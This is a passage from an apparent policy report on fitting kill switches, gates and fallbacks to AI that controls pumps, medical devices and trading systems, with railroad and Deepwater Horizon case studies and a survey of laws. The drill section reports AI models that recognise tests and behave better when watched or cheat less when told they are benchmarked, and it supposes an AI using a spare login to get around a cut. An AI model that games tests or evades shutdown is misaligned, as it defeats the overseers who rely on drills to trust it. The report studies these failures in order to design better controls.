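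Purchase records don't reliably show where AI is running. Bhargava, the technology lawyer interviewed by TechTarget, says that companies, especially larger ones, don't always know when AI functions are turned on in their systems. The operator should therefore ask each supplier in writing which functions use AI, what those functions can change, and whether the supplier can switch them on remotely.

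CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate note that some modern industrial controllers run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads. A utility that looks only for AI servers would miss these models.

A simple test of autonomy is whether the software could change anything with no one on duty. A program that only recommends pump settings is not autonomous unless a script applies its recommendations automatically.

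Engineers should map control paths by starting at the equipment and working backwards, because starting from the AI tends to reveal only the paths people already know about. For a pump, they list every cable, radio link and account that can change its speed, then find out who or what is at the other end. For an ordering agent in a hospital, they list every connection that can create an order. Several weeks of network records help reveal rarely used paths, such as a monthly job or a supplier's maintenance line.

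### Three ways to add the switch

Operators can retrofit a kill switch in three ways. They can install an external gate, which is a relay or small separate controller between the AI and the equipment. They can update the existing controller's firmware (its built-in software) so that it can refuse the AI's commands. Or they can replace the equipment with a version that has a switch built in.

| | External gate | Firmware update | Replacement |
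|---|---|---|---|
| **Strength** | High, if every path goes through it | Low to medium, because it is still software | Potentially the highest |
| **Cost** | Moderate, mostly for labour | Low per device, once the supplier has written it | High |
| **Downtime** | Usually hours | Usually minutes, unless the update fails | Days to months |
| **Approval** | Often an internal review | Depends on what the update changes | Often a full approval |

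The gate is usually the best choice for plants and trading firms, because it works with old equipment and doesn't need the AI supplier's help. It doesn't work for a sealed insulin pump, so the manufacturer has to change the firmware or design a new pump.

A firmware update is a reasonable temporary measure, provided the AI cannot change the firmware. Many industrial controllers have a key switch that blocks changes to their programs, which helps if staff keep it locked. The main danger is that a faulty update can disable every device that receives it, so operators should install each update on a few devices first. Replacing equipment makes most sense when it is near the end of its life.

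### When a change needs new approval

Adding a safety feature can require the same approval as any other change. In the United States, many medical devices reach the market through a filing called a premarket notification. The manufacturer must file a new one for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to its intended use. Adding a circuit that disconnects an insulin pump's algorithm would almost certainly meet the first condition. Manufacturers can agree on some future changes with the FDA in advance, which would suit a planned series of updates.

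A hospital should not open a ventilator to fit its own relay, because it could damage the device and might take on the legal duties of a manufacturer. Blocking an AI agent that places orders at the point where its requests enter the record system usually avoids these risks, because nobody has to alter a device.

IEC 61511 requires a plant's operator to analyse the effects of modifying a safety instrumented system before making the change, and to assess the modified system before returning it to service. In most industries the operator arranges this itself and does not need a new licence, although nuclear plants face stricter rules. American rules for plants with large amounts of hazardous chemicals require a review of most changes, but not of replacement parts that meet the same specification.

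A gate on the normal control line may affect the safety system even if no one modifies that system. Suppose engineers designed a high-pressure trip expecting it to act once every ten years, but the fallback controller lets the pressure reach the limit twice a year. The trip now has to work 20 times as often, and the original reliability calculation no longer applies.

Trading systems are the quickest to change. Under the EU rules described earlier, a firm must test a substantial update, and someone chosen by senior management must authorise it. The firm may also have to repeat an exchange's test of whether the two systems work together. Brokers in the EU and the United States generally do not need a regulator's approval before using a new order gate.

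Railroads have less freedom because they must ask their regulator before making certain changes to an approved train-control system, under rules revised in the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2021). This gives the regulator a chance to catch mistakes but can delay improvements.

### Old equipment and missing fallbacks

An AI installed last year may be operating a 40-year-old valve. Pumps, valves and breakers often last for decades, and their controllers can stay in service for 20 years or more. Utilities keep old controllers because they usually still work, and replacing one means shutting down part of the plant, rewriting the control program and testing it again.

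Older controllers may accept commands from anything on the same network without checking the sender. They may also lack the memory for a firmware update, or the supplier may have gone out of business. In these cases, an external gate is the only practical method short of replacing the controller. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn that old equipment and AI may use different communication protocols or data formats. Where a utility has installed a converter to translate between them, the converter's output is a convenient place for the gate, as long as no other path bypasses it.

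The fallback can be harder to restore than the control line. A utility modernising a station may remove the local control panel, the valve handwheel or the old level switch. It then has to reinstall some of these before a kill switch is safe to use.

Staff can lose the skills too. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate suggest training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature and voltage readings, and their own senses. A good exercise is to run each site on its fallback for a full week before returning control to the AI, which tests the equipment and gives every shift some practice.

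### When the AI is in the cloud

A customer who uses AI over the internet has no AI hardware to modify, but may still own the equipment that the AI controls. A water company, for example, can put a gate on its own pump.

Some AI systems run entirely on other companies' equipment, so the customer has no hardware to disconnect. Suppose a company's accounting software runs in the cloud, and the vendor adds an AI agent that pays suppliers through the vendor's own link to the bank. The customer can ask the bank to cap payments or to require approval from a device that only the customer holds. If the bank cannot do either, the remaining protection is the contract with the vendor, which should require the vendor to keep new AI functions off until the customer turns them on and should set a maximum time for stopping them. If a stop fails, the contract can only provide compensation.

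### How American railroads fitted an automatic stop

Positive train control (PTC) on American railroads is the best-documented retrofit of an automatic stop required by law. PTC compares a train's position and speed with the limits for that stretch of track, and slows or stops the train if the driver does not.

In 1922 federal regulators ordered 49 railroads to install automatic stop systems on about 5,000 miles of track, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018). But much of the network still had none in September 2008, when a commuter train passed a red signal in Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The next month Congress passed a law requiring PTC, a newer form of automatic stop, by the end of 2015 on main lines with regular passenger trains and on busy freight lines that carried certain toxic materials.

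Most railroads missed the deadline. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015), a report by Congress's audit office, covered 29 railroads. Twenty expected to finish one to five years late, and three could not give a date. Congress then moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that met certain conditions. GAO found that almost all the railroads received the two-year extension. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that PTC was operating on all 57,536 required route miles, so the job took 12 years instead of seven.

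GAO's interviews in 2015 give a detailed picture of the causes. The last column suggests how an AI retrofit could avoid the same problem.

| Cause of delay | What happened | What to do in an AI retrofit |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished technology | PTC needed more than 20 major components, many of them new | Use relays and controllers already on sale |
| Few suppliers | Only two companies were making the central servers, and one commuter railroad said some costs had tripled | Order early, and expect higher prices if everyone has the same deadline |
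| Testing | 22 of the 29 railroads named it as an actual or possible problem, and one found thousands of defects | Finish one site before buying parts for the rest |
| Limited access | A railroad with a single track could work only on Sundays and in four-hour periods at night | Combine the work with planned maintenance |
| Shared track | 19 of the 29 had trouble, or expected it, making their systems work with other railroads' trains | Keep the gate independent of other companies' systems |
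| Slow approval | The regulator had 13 technical staff, safety plans could exceed 5,000 pages, and the first review took about seven months | Agree on a standard design with the regulator |
| Missing permits | Freight railroads put up about 10,000 radio poles without a required review, then lost at least a year | Check what approval is needed before installing anything |

Some railroads tried to save time by installing equipment before its software was ready. This made testing harder, because they were fixing defects and fitting new parts at the same time.

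PTC was also expensive. In 2009 the regulator estimated it would cost more than $10 billion to install and $850 million a year to maintain, but bring only $90 million a year in safety benefits. By 2018 its installation estimate was about $14 billion. Mass Transit's *FRA* (2020) put spending at nearly $11.5 billion for the large freight railroads and an estimated $4 billion for the commuter railroads, or about $270,000 per route mile in total. The federal government supplied about $3.4 billion in grants and loans.

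The costs continued after installation. In GAO's *Commuter Rail* (2024), 17 commuter railroads gave full estimates of what they spent to run and maintain PTC in 2022. The median was about 4% of total operating costs, and the highest was 12%. Fifteen of the 17 expected the cost to rise.

On the official figures, PTC was poor value. Most deaths on American railroads involve trespassers or road crossings, which PTC does not address. But the delay also did harm. Federal accident investigators said PTC could have prevented 22 accidents between 2008 and 2018. They said the same about a derailment in Philadelphia in May 2015, which killed eight people when a train entered a curve at 106 miles an hour, more than twice the limit. Amtrak had not installed automatic train control on that stretch, on the basis of a risk analysis. Anyone who ranks sites for a retrofit could make the same kind of mistake.

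Operators need a plan for when an installed safety system fails. In 2023, positive train control failed to start on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains because of faults outside the locomotive, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024). Those trains generally could not leave, so a fault in a central computer could strand passengers. The agency proposed that when a fault affected several trains, they could run under speed limits for 24 hours and much more slowly after that. In December 2025, two Florida railroads asked the agency for permission to operate during a temporary outage. A law that requires a kill switch should likewise state what operators may do while the switch is under repair.

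Drivers still need their old skills. In a 2026 safety advisory, the Federal Railroad Administration described seven recent accidents in which crews failed to follow the rules for restricted speed, a slow speed at which the crew must watch for obstacles and be ready to stop. The advisory particularly emphasized a positive train control (PTC) mode used at restricted speed.

The comparison between positive train control (PTC) and AI has limits. Stopping a train is usually safe, so PTC needs much less of a fallback than an insulin pump does. PTC relies heavily on software and radio, and it protects against mistakes by drivers, who are rarely trying to defeat it. Congress could also list the kinds of accident it wanted to prevent, and such a list would be much harder to write for a general-purpose agent.

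The railroads had a harder job in other ways, because their systems had to work on one another's trains across the country, while a utility's gate only has to work with its own pump. The 12-year PTC project is therefore a poor guide to how long fitting a relay at a pumping station would take. It is more relevant to plans such as AI chip licensing, which need many companies and governments to use compatible equipment.

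### How long new chips would take

The estimate mentioned earlier, of 18 months to four years to develop controls for AI chips, comes from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne and colleagues for an American think tank. Ansari cites the same researchers for a further four years before enough of the new chips would be in use. The total is:

- **Fastest:** 1.5 + 4 = 5.5 years
- **Slowest:** 4 + 4 = 8 years

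If companies started in January 2027, made a serious effort from the first day and had no major setbacks, the new chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035. Many older chips would still be running then.

CNAS suggests starting with firmware updates on exported chips, which would be much quicker than waiting for new chips but easier to defeat. A hospital or utility that already uses AI should not wait for a new chip if it can put a gate on its own equipment.

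### A plan for one water utility

Suppose a utility has an AI that controls equipment at 50 sites. The costs and savings below are assumptions, so an actual utility would need its own figures. Each kill switch also costs $1,000 a year to test and maintain, which the last column subtracts from the AI's savings.

| Sites | Worst likely harm | Ease of retrofit | Cost per switch | AI saves per site each year | Years to recover the cost |
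|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 treatment works, where the AI sets the chlorine dose | Unsafe water across the city | Hard: the manual panel has gone | $150,000 | $10,000 | 17 |
| 6 pumping stations with no storage tank | A hospital district loses water within minutes | Moderate | $40,000 | $20,000 | 2.1 |
| 30 pumping stations with tanks | A flood or shortage within hours | Easy: the old level controls still work | $15,000 | $8,000 | 2.1 |
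| 12 pressure valves | Low pressure in a few streets | Hard: the controllers are sealed | $25,000 | $2,000 | 25 |

It is better for a utility to rank its sites by potential harm and use ease of retrofitting to choose what to do at each one. If it multiplied scores for harm and ease instead, a site that scores 5 for harm and 1 for ease would get 5 points, while a much less dangerous site that scores 2 for harm and 5 for ease would get 10. The utility would then retrofit the less dangerous site first.

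At the treatment works, the utility unplugs the line that carries the AI's commands in the first week but keeps sending it data. The AI can still recommend a chlorine dose, but an operator sets it. This immediately removes most of the danger and probably keeps much of the saving. The $150,000 switch would take too long to pay for itself.

At stations without tanks, the old controls take over immediately, and the AI gets control back only after each station has a gate. The lost savings total less than $90,000, even if some of the work takes longer than planned.

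At stations with tanks, the AI stays in control until engineers fit the gates. In the meantime, staff can use a soft pause, and they have hours to react if something goes wrong. Two of these stations get the first gates, because mistakes there are easier to correct.

The utility withdraws the AI from the pressure valves and returns them to fixed settings. If the sealed controllers are due for replacement in eight years, the utility can buy ones with a kill switch at that point and decide whether the AI is worth bringing back.

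The 36 gates cost $690,000. They let the AI keep saving $324,000 a year after maintenance, so the utility recovers the cost in just over two years. This calculation shows whether the AI is worth keeping in control, but the utility should not use it to justify leaving the AI in control without a switch.

The schedule depends mostly on access. Design, ordering and workshop tests take from March to August. If each station without a tank needs three nights of work and each station with a tank needs one, the work takes 48 nights, or 24 weeks at two nights a week. If a quarter of it has to be repeated, the total rises to 60 nights, or 30 weeks. Starting in September would avoid the summer peak in demand and finish around the end of March.

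Each gate needs an internal review before the AI goes back into service, and each station should run on its fallback for a week. The utility also has to update its map whenever a supplier adds a function or connection, because the change could create a path around a gate that worked when it was installed.

### Retrofit, restrict or withdraw

Retrofitting makes sense if a switch can block every path the AI can act through and the fallback can run the process safely until people take over. If the AI cannot do serious harm before someone notices, a soft pause may be enough.

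If a safe retrofit is impossible or costs too much, the operator should restrict the AI to advice by removing its ability to send commands, since an "advice only" setting is easy to change back. The people reviewing its recommendations also need enough time to consider each one. Someone who receives 300 in an eight-hour shift has at most 96 seconds for each and will probably start approving them without thinking.

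Operators should withdraw an AI that acts too quickly for people to approve its decisions if nobody can provide a safe fallback. Railroads had a similar option, because the regulator let them leave positive train control (PTC) off lines that would no longer carry passengers or the most toxic cargo. This exemption was expected to remove about 10,000 of the 70,000 miles first covered. Withdrawal may have to be gradual when someone depends on the AI. For example, a patient whose insulin pump has no manual mode needs another way to take insulin before giving up the pump.

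## Testing the switch and preventing false stops and misuse

A utility that has just fitted 36 gates needs tests that find hidden faults before an emergency. The last-resort device on the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had several hidden faults that the operators' routine tests could not have found.

### How the last resort failed on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the well that the Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling. The explosions and fire killed 11 people. The rig had a blowout preventer on the seabed, a stack of large valves for sealing the well. One part, the blind shear ram, had blades to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. A dead-man's switch was supposed to close the ram if the preventer lost power, communication and hydraulic pressure from the rig.

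The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents, concluded in 2014 that the dead-man's switch probably did fire. The switch had two control units, the blue and yellow pods. Either could close the ram, but both had wiring faults.

- **Blue pod:** Missing or disconnected wires made the pod respond as if the rig had already lost contact. It stayed on alert until its 27-volt battery ran down, some time before the accident.
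- **Yellow pod:** A critical valve had two coils, so that one could open it if the other failed. Because of a wiring mistake, the coils worked against each other. The valve probably opened only because another battery was dead, which left one coil unopposed.

The ram therefore moved, but the pipe had buckled and was off-centre, and the blades punctured it without cutting all the way through. The crew had sealed the well a few minutes earlier by closing a different valve, but the puncture let the oil and gas flow again. Other investigators had assumed that the pipe bent days later, and the CSB could not rule out every alternative.

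| Gap in the testing | On the rig | For an AI kill switch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had to test the emergency function | Weekly tests closed the ram at low pressure, but an emergency used a separate high-pressure function | Trigger the real cut, not a "test mode" |
| A working backup can hide a fault | A test of the whole system would pass if either pod worked | Disable one channel and test the other, then swap them |
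| Parts can work alone but not together | Each coil could open the valve by itself, but the two together could not | Test the channels separately, then together |
| A weak battery can look healthy | A battery can recover some voltage when nothing is drawing on it | Test batteries under their normal load and at their working temperature |
| The device may be too weak for the job | The ram could not reliably cut the thicker pipe used for most of the drilling | Test when the AI is busiest |

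The manufacturer's factory test would have caught both wiring faults. It checked each of the four electronic modules separately, cutting the power first and the hydraulic pressure second, and then reversing the order. The CSB found no record that anyone had tested the miswired valve. Mary Beth Mulcahy, a CSB investigator quoted in *Safety board faults key device* (2014), said the companies had followed the industry's testing standard instead of running the individual tests the manufacturer suggested.

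After the accident, the yellow pod completed its emergency sequence in all three tests. Its battery died after a delay during the first test, and from then on the wiring fault had no effect. A technician who replaced that battery during routine maintenance would probably have disabled the pod.

The CSB found a similar problem at a BP refinery in Texas City, which exploded in 2005. Technicians tested a high-level alarm by pushing its float up with a metal rod, which hid a defect in the float. Raising the liquid level would have revealed it.

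### Running a full drill

A drill at the pumping station described earlier, where a relay switches the pump from the AI to a basic level control, could go like this:

1. In the workshop, technicians test every relay, sensor and battery separately and then together.
2. At the station, with the AI in control, they raise the water in the level sensor's chamber until the reading passes the trip point.
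3. A recorder that the AI cannot reach logs when the reading passed the limit, when the AI's commands stopped and when the fallback had slowed the pump to a stop.
4. Staff check for surviving copies and queued actions, using the coverage test described earlier.
5. The station stays on its fallback through at least one change of shift, and for longer than the AI's longest schedule. If the AI sends instructions 24 hours ahead, a leftover command may not show up until the next day.
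6. An operator resets the switch with a key and confirms that the AI stays off until someone gives a separate start command.

The handover in step 3 should take no more than four minutes, because the monitor reads the level once a minute and the fallback needs three minutes to slow the pump. If it takes six, the trip point is too close to the rim of the tank.

Drills with a live AI can cause harm. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, then tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work. A utility should likewise set a water level at which staff will abandon the drill, and have someone at the pump ready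 to take over.

One passed drill is weak evidence of reliability. After n passes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is 10% after 30 passes, and it takes about 300 to lower it to 1%. A utility that drills 36 identical gates every month gets 432 results a year, and if all are passes, the limit is about 0.7%. A hospital with a single switch can't collect that much evidence, so it has to rely more on tests of the parts.

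### Records that an outsider can check

According to the CSB, a test record may include the date, the tester's name, the equipment's serial number, a description of the test, the result compared with a preset standard, and any repairs needed. For an AI kill switch, the record should also include the AI's version, the number of copies running, the battery voltage under load, and the times from the independent recorder.

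The operator should send each record to an outside auditor on the day of the drill, before anyone has a reason to alter it. The auditor should also choose some of the sites and dates, because an operator will tend to choose quiet days and the best-maintained sites. A record with no failures over several years deserves closer scrutiny, because the tests may be too easy.

### What a passed drill does not show

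A drill tests the AI's behaviour as well as the relay, including whether the AI tries another route to the pump after the cut. The relay opens the same way whether or not the AI knows about the drill, but an AI that recognises a drill might not use a spare login that it would use in a real emergency. The search for surviving activity would then find nothing.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that one Anthropic model privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. The rate was especially high in scenarios about resisting shutdown. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly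 the American level within months.

It is less clear how much this changes what models do. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, so a test can make a model look less safe than it is. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its results, but telling it the purpose of the test moved them substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the opposite direction when it was wrong.

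*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative forum post, describes a quick experiment that points to a more worrying effect. The experiment measured how often Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task that made cheating easy. The rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line also hints at the purpose of the test, so this result may be consistent with the OpenAI study.

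Developers have not settled how much awareness of a test changes their newest models' behaviour. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of a test was linked to a specific choice it made. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could appear harmless in tests and behave differently once in use.

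Operators can reduce the problem by making drills and real stops look the same to the AI. They can stop it at irregular times during normal work, sometimes for maintenance and sometimes as a drill, without telling it which. The independence test described earlier also helps, because a human tester will really try to get around the cut. Good behavior by the AI during a drill does not justify leaving any route around the cut open.

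### Deciding when to stop

An operator rarely knows whether a danger is real. Let p be the probability that it is, H the harm that a successful stop would avert, e the chance that the stop works, and C the cost of stopping. Carrying on has an expected cost of pH. Stopping costs C for certain, plus p(1 − e)H because the stop may fail. Stopping is better when:

**C + p(1 − e)H < pH, or p > C / (eH)**

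If stopping costs $2 million, the harm is $100 million and the stop works nine times in ten, stopping is justified when the probability of harm exceeds 2 / (0.9 × 100), or about 2.2%. Above that threshold, the operator should stop even if the alarm is probably false.

At exactly that threshold, about one stop in 45 is justified. The 45 stops cost $90 million, and the one made in a real emergency has a 90% chance of avoiding $100 million of harm, for an expected saving of $90 million. A manager who reprimands staff for each of the other 44 stops will teach them to wait too long.

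When stopping endangers patients, C and H can be numbers of people seriously harmed. Suppose an AI controls drug infusions on several wards, and a dangerous fault would harm ten patients. If the hospital stops the AI at night, when too few nurses are on duty, the stop will harm two patients on average.

| Situation | Cost of stopping (C) | Harm averted (H) | Chance it works (e) | Stop if the probability exceeds |
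|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $2 million | $100 million | 0.9 | 2.2% |
| Unreliable switch | $2 million | $100 million | 0.5 | 4% |
| Late stop, with most of the harm already done | $2 million | $20 million | 0.9 | 11% |
| Hospital with too few nurses | 2 patients | 10 patients | 0.9 | 22% |
| Hospital with a rehearsed fallback | 0.1 patients | 10 patients | 0.9 | 1.1% |

The fallback makes the biggest difference because it lets staff act on a much weaker suspicion. If the stop would harm 10 patients, the threshold would be 111%, so pressing the switch would never be justified. The hospital would have to bring in staff first.

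These figures are guesses in most real cases. The operator should estimate them before any emergency and turn the result into a simple instruction, such as "stop if two alarms sound".

### Preventing false stops with more than one sensor

An automatic trigger needs the same calculation. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs in one hour out of 10,000. A sensor detects 99% of these faults but gives a false alarm in 1% of normal hours. The table assumes the sensors fail independently.

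| Rule for stopping | False stops a year | Real dangers missed | Chance that a stop is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 88 | 1% | 1% |
| Both of two sensors | 0.9 | 2% | 50% |
| Any two of three sensors | 2.6 | 0.03% | 25% |

With a threshold of 2.2%, an alarm from only one sensor does not justify a stop. The best rule here is to stop when two out of three sensors raise an alarm, since this misses very few real dangers and avoids most false stops. Staff can also test or replace one sensor while the other two keep working. The sensors should be of different types so that they are less likely to fail together.

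### Should a person or a sensor pull the trigger?

People often miss failures that have no obvious signs. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible check, and sometimes contained a defect that passed the checks. Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Programming is different from watching a pump, but an operator has a similar problem when an AI makes a bad decision and every reading looks normal.

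Frequent requests for approval make this worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is tired and likely to approve a malicious one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity both regard this approval fatigue as a core weakness, and describes work at Google DeepMind on attacks that could deliberately cause it. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), human review can also break down long before any visible failure, because agents work faster than people can check.

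Operators' skills also fade. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this observation with AI agents. It is a position paper, and much of its recent evidence comes from office work and programming, but the older research on automation in general supports the same conclusion.

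The Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. These users may be saving their attention for the actions that need it, although the finding does not show whether they interrupt at the right times.

Even alert people can be too slow. On the Deepwater Horizon, a crew member pressed the emergency disconnect button on the bridge between three and seven minutes after the first explosion, and there was no sign that it worked. The CSB says it is difficult to expect fewer than one failure in 100 when a system depends on a human response.

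All this supports automatic trips for fast, measurable dangers and a button for everything else. Operators' screens should also expose problems that are easy to miss, for example by showing the AI's commands next to what the fallback controller would have done. A large difference between the two is easier to notice than a wrong but plausible number shown alone.

### The switch as a target

An attacker can disable a kill switch to remove its protection, or trigger it to shut down a plant or a hospital system.

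In 2017 attackers installed the Triton malware on the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) says Triton gave them complete remote control of equipment meant to shut the plant down safely. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment alleging that a Russian government employee and others designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal. Instead, faults in the malware caused two automatic shutdowns, and the investigation that followed uncovered the attack.

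The plant was lucky that the malware had faults, but good design also helped. The safety controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state, as a switch should when its signals are no longer reliable. Triton also showed that attackers can reach a separate safety system through its network connections. The FBI advises operators to keep safety systems on isolated networks and in locked cabinets, to audit the physical keys, and to sound an alarm whenever a controller's key is set to allow program changes. A simple relay with no software avoids this kind of attack, although someone could still tamper with its wiring.

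In August 2023, people misused a radio signal that makes trains in Poland brake in an emergency. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reports that false signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains over a weekend, and that sending one appeared to need very little equipment. Another 25 trains stopped the following Tuesday, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023). Police arrested two men, one of them a police officer, over some of the signals (Notes from Poland, *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system*, 2023).

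Letting anyone send an emergency signal saves time when a train is heading for an obstacle, but letting anyone trigger a switch for hospital ventilators would be dangerous.

### Who may press, and how many must agree

Klaassen and Frazier complain that proposals for AI kill switches leave it unclear who would activate the switch. That depends mainly on how much the switch would stop.

| | Speed | False stops | Abuse |
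|---|---|---|---|
| Local button | Seconds if someone is nearby, much longer at an unstaffed site | Accidental presses, but each affects only one site | Needs physical access |
| Remote command | Seconds from anywhere, while the link works | One mistake can stop many sites | A stolen login or forged signal can stop many sites |
| Approval by several people | Minutes or longer | Fewest | Needs several dishonest people or stolen keys, but an attacker can also prevent a stop by making approvers unreachable |

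Requiring more people to approve a stop makes it less likely that the stop will happen in time. Suppose three managers can approve a stop, and each independently has an 80% chance of answering within five minutes. If every manager who answers says yes, the chance of getting approval in time is 99% when one must agree, 90% when two must, and 51% when all three must. Requiring all three would therefore leave the AI running after five minutes in about half of emergencies.

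A water utility could let anyone on site press the stop button for one pump, and let a single control room operator stop the AI at one station remotely. Stopping it at every station at once could require two of three managers, each with a physical key. Automatic trips would need no approval. Signed commands, like the licences for AI chips, would make a remote stop harder to forge. If the remote link fails, each local button must still work.

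Restarting the AI should require approval from more people than stopping it, so that one person can stop it on suspicion but an attacker or an impatient manager cannot restart it alone. The system should record who pressed the switch and why every time, so that the utility can spot misuse without punishing honest mistakes. A patient with an insulin pump should be able to turn off its algorithm without anyone's permission.

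Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue in the Washington Examiner article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* that requiring kill switches would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. Their concern is well founded for a remote command that can stop thousands of systems, since anyone who stole it could shut them all down. It applies much less to a button on the wall of one pumping station, because an attacker would have to go there to press it.

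## Writing the mandate: what laws and bills require

Most organisations can decide who may press a kill switch. A law matters more where an organisation would otherwise have no switch, or an untested one. European lawmakers have attached the duty to particular products and uses, such as medical devices. The American bills of 2026 attach it to the companies that develop the largest models, so the two approaches affect a hospital or a water company very differently.

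The practical effect of such a law depends on five details: who it covers, what must stop, whether the stop mechanism must be hardware, who may order a stop, and what review follows.

### European rules for products and uses

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a general duty to provide a stop. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The supplier must design such a system so that the person overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. That person must also be able to ignore or reverse the system's decisions.

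The reference to a safe state is the best part of Article 14, and the American bills have nothing as direct. But the article does not define the safe state or set a maximum stopping time, and a soft pause could count as a "similar procedure".

It applies unevenly across the three sectors. An insulin pump that chooses its own doses is in the EU's highest risk class for medical devices, so its algorithm is also high-risk under the AI Act. A hospital agent that books appointments is generally not high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring for individuals but not trading.

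For utilities, the list covers AI used as a "safety component" in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which seems to cover an AI that runs pumps. But according to the Act's introductory notes, these components protect the infrastructure without being needed for it to function, as with a system that monitors water pressure. A utility could therefore argue that the list excludes an AI that varies pump speed to save electricity, even though a mistake could flood a street.

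The original timetable applied these duties to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, at the latest. A hospital buying a device should therefore ask for the stop in the contract instead of assuming that the law already requires it. The Act also requires few retrofits, because it generally exempts systems in use before the duties begin unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

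The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is closer to a hardware rule. Most machines must have an emergency-stop device that latches much as ISO 13850 describes. A machine whose behaviour changes as it learns must also stay within its defined task and range of movement, and people must be able to correct it at any time. These rules suit a pump, but the emergency stop halts the machine and not the AI, so a utility would still need a separate AI cutoff. The regulation excludes high-voltage switchgear, including many of the breakers in a power grid.

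### Montana and California

In 2025, Montana passed a law that directly addresses AI that controls critical infrastructure. As introduced, the bill required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to have a fallback that was tested every year. Legislators removed those duties before passing the bill. The final law requires only a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, and operators can write the policy after they start using the AI.

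Montana's Right to Compute Act is mainly meant to limit regulation. It requires state restrictions on the private use of computers to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A rule requiring a cutoff at a water plant could probably meet that test, but requiring one in every AI chip might not.

California came close to requiring a kill switch in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill covering models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have needed a way to promptly shut down all training and every copy under their control. The bill left control of the switch with developers, although TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* calls it the most direct attempt to legislate for kill switches that governments could use.

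Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, objecting in part that it singled out the most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. The same criticism applies to the federal bills that followed.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover only companies that operate an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing, or a product built on such a system. The company must also offer the technology to outside customers and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

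Whether a model meets the $100 million threshold depends on the market price of cloud computing, which changes. A model that took 40 million hours of chip time would cost $120 million at $3 an hour, so the bill would cover it. At $2 an hour, the same model would cost $80 million and might not be covered, although it would be no safer. The Secretary of Homeland Security could correct this, because the bill requires annual updates to the definitions.

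Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, end all access to it, or suspend a single account or pattern of use. Suspending a single account would let a developer cut off one hospital's faulty agent and leave the others working. The bill requires only a "technical capability", so software would satisfy it. It sets no stopping time, reliability target or required test, though the Secretary could add them by rule.

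The Secretary could order a stop after a "covered incident", which includes:

- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage
- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down
- an AI hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which an AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

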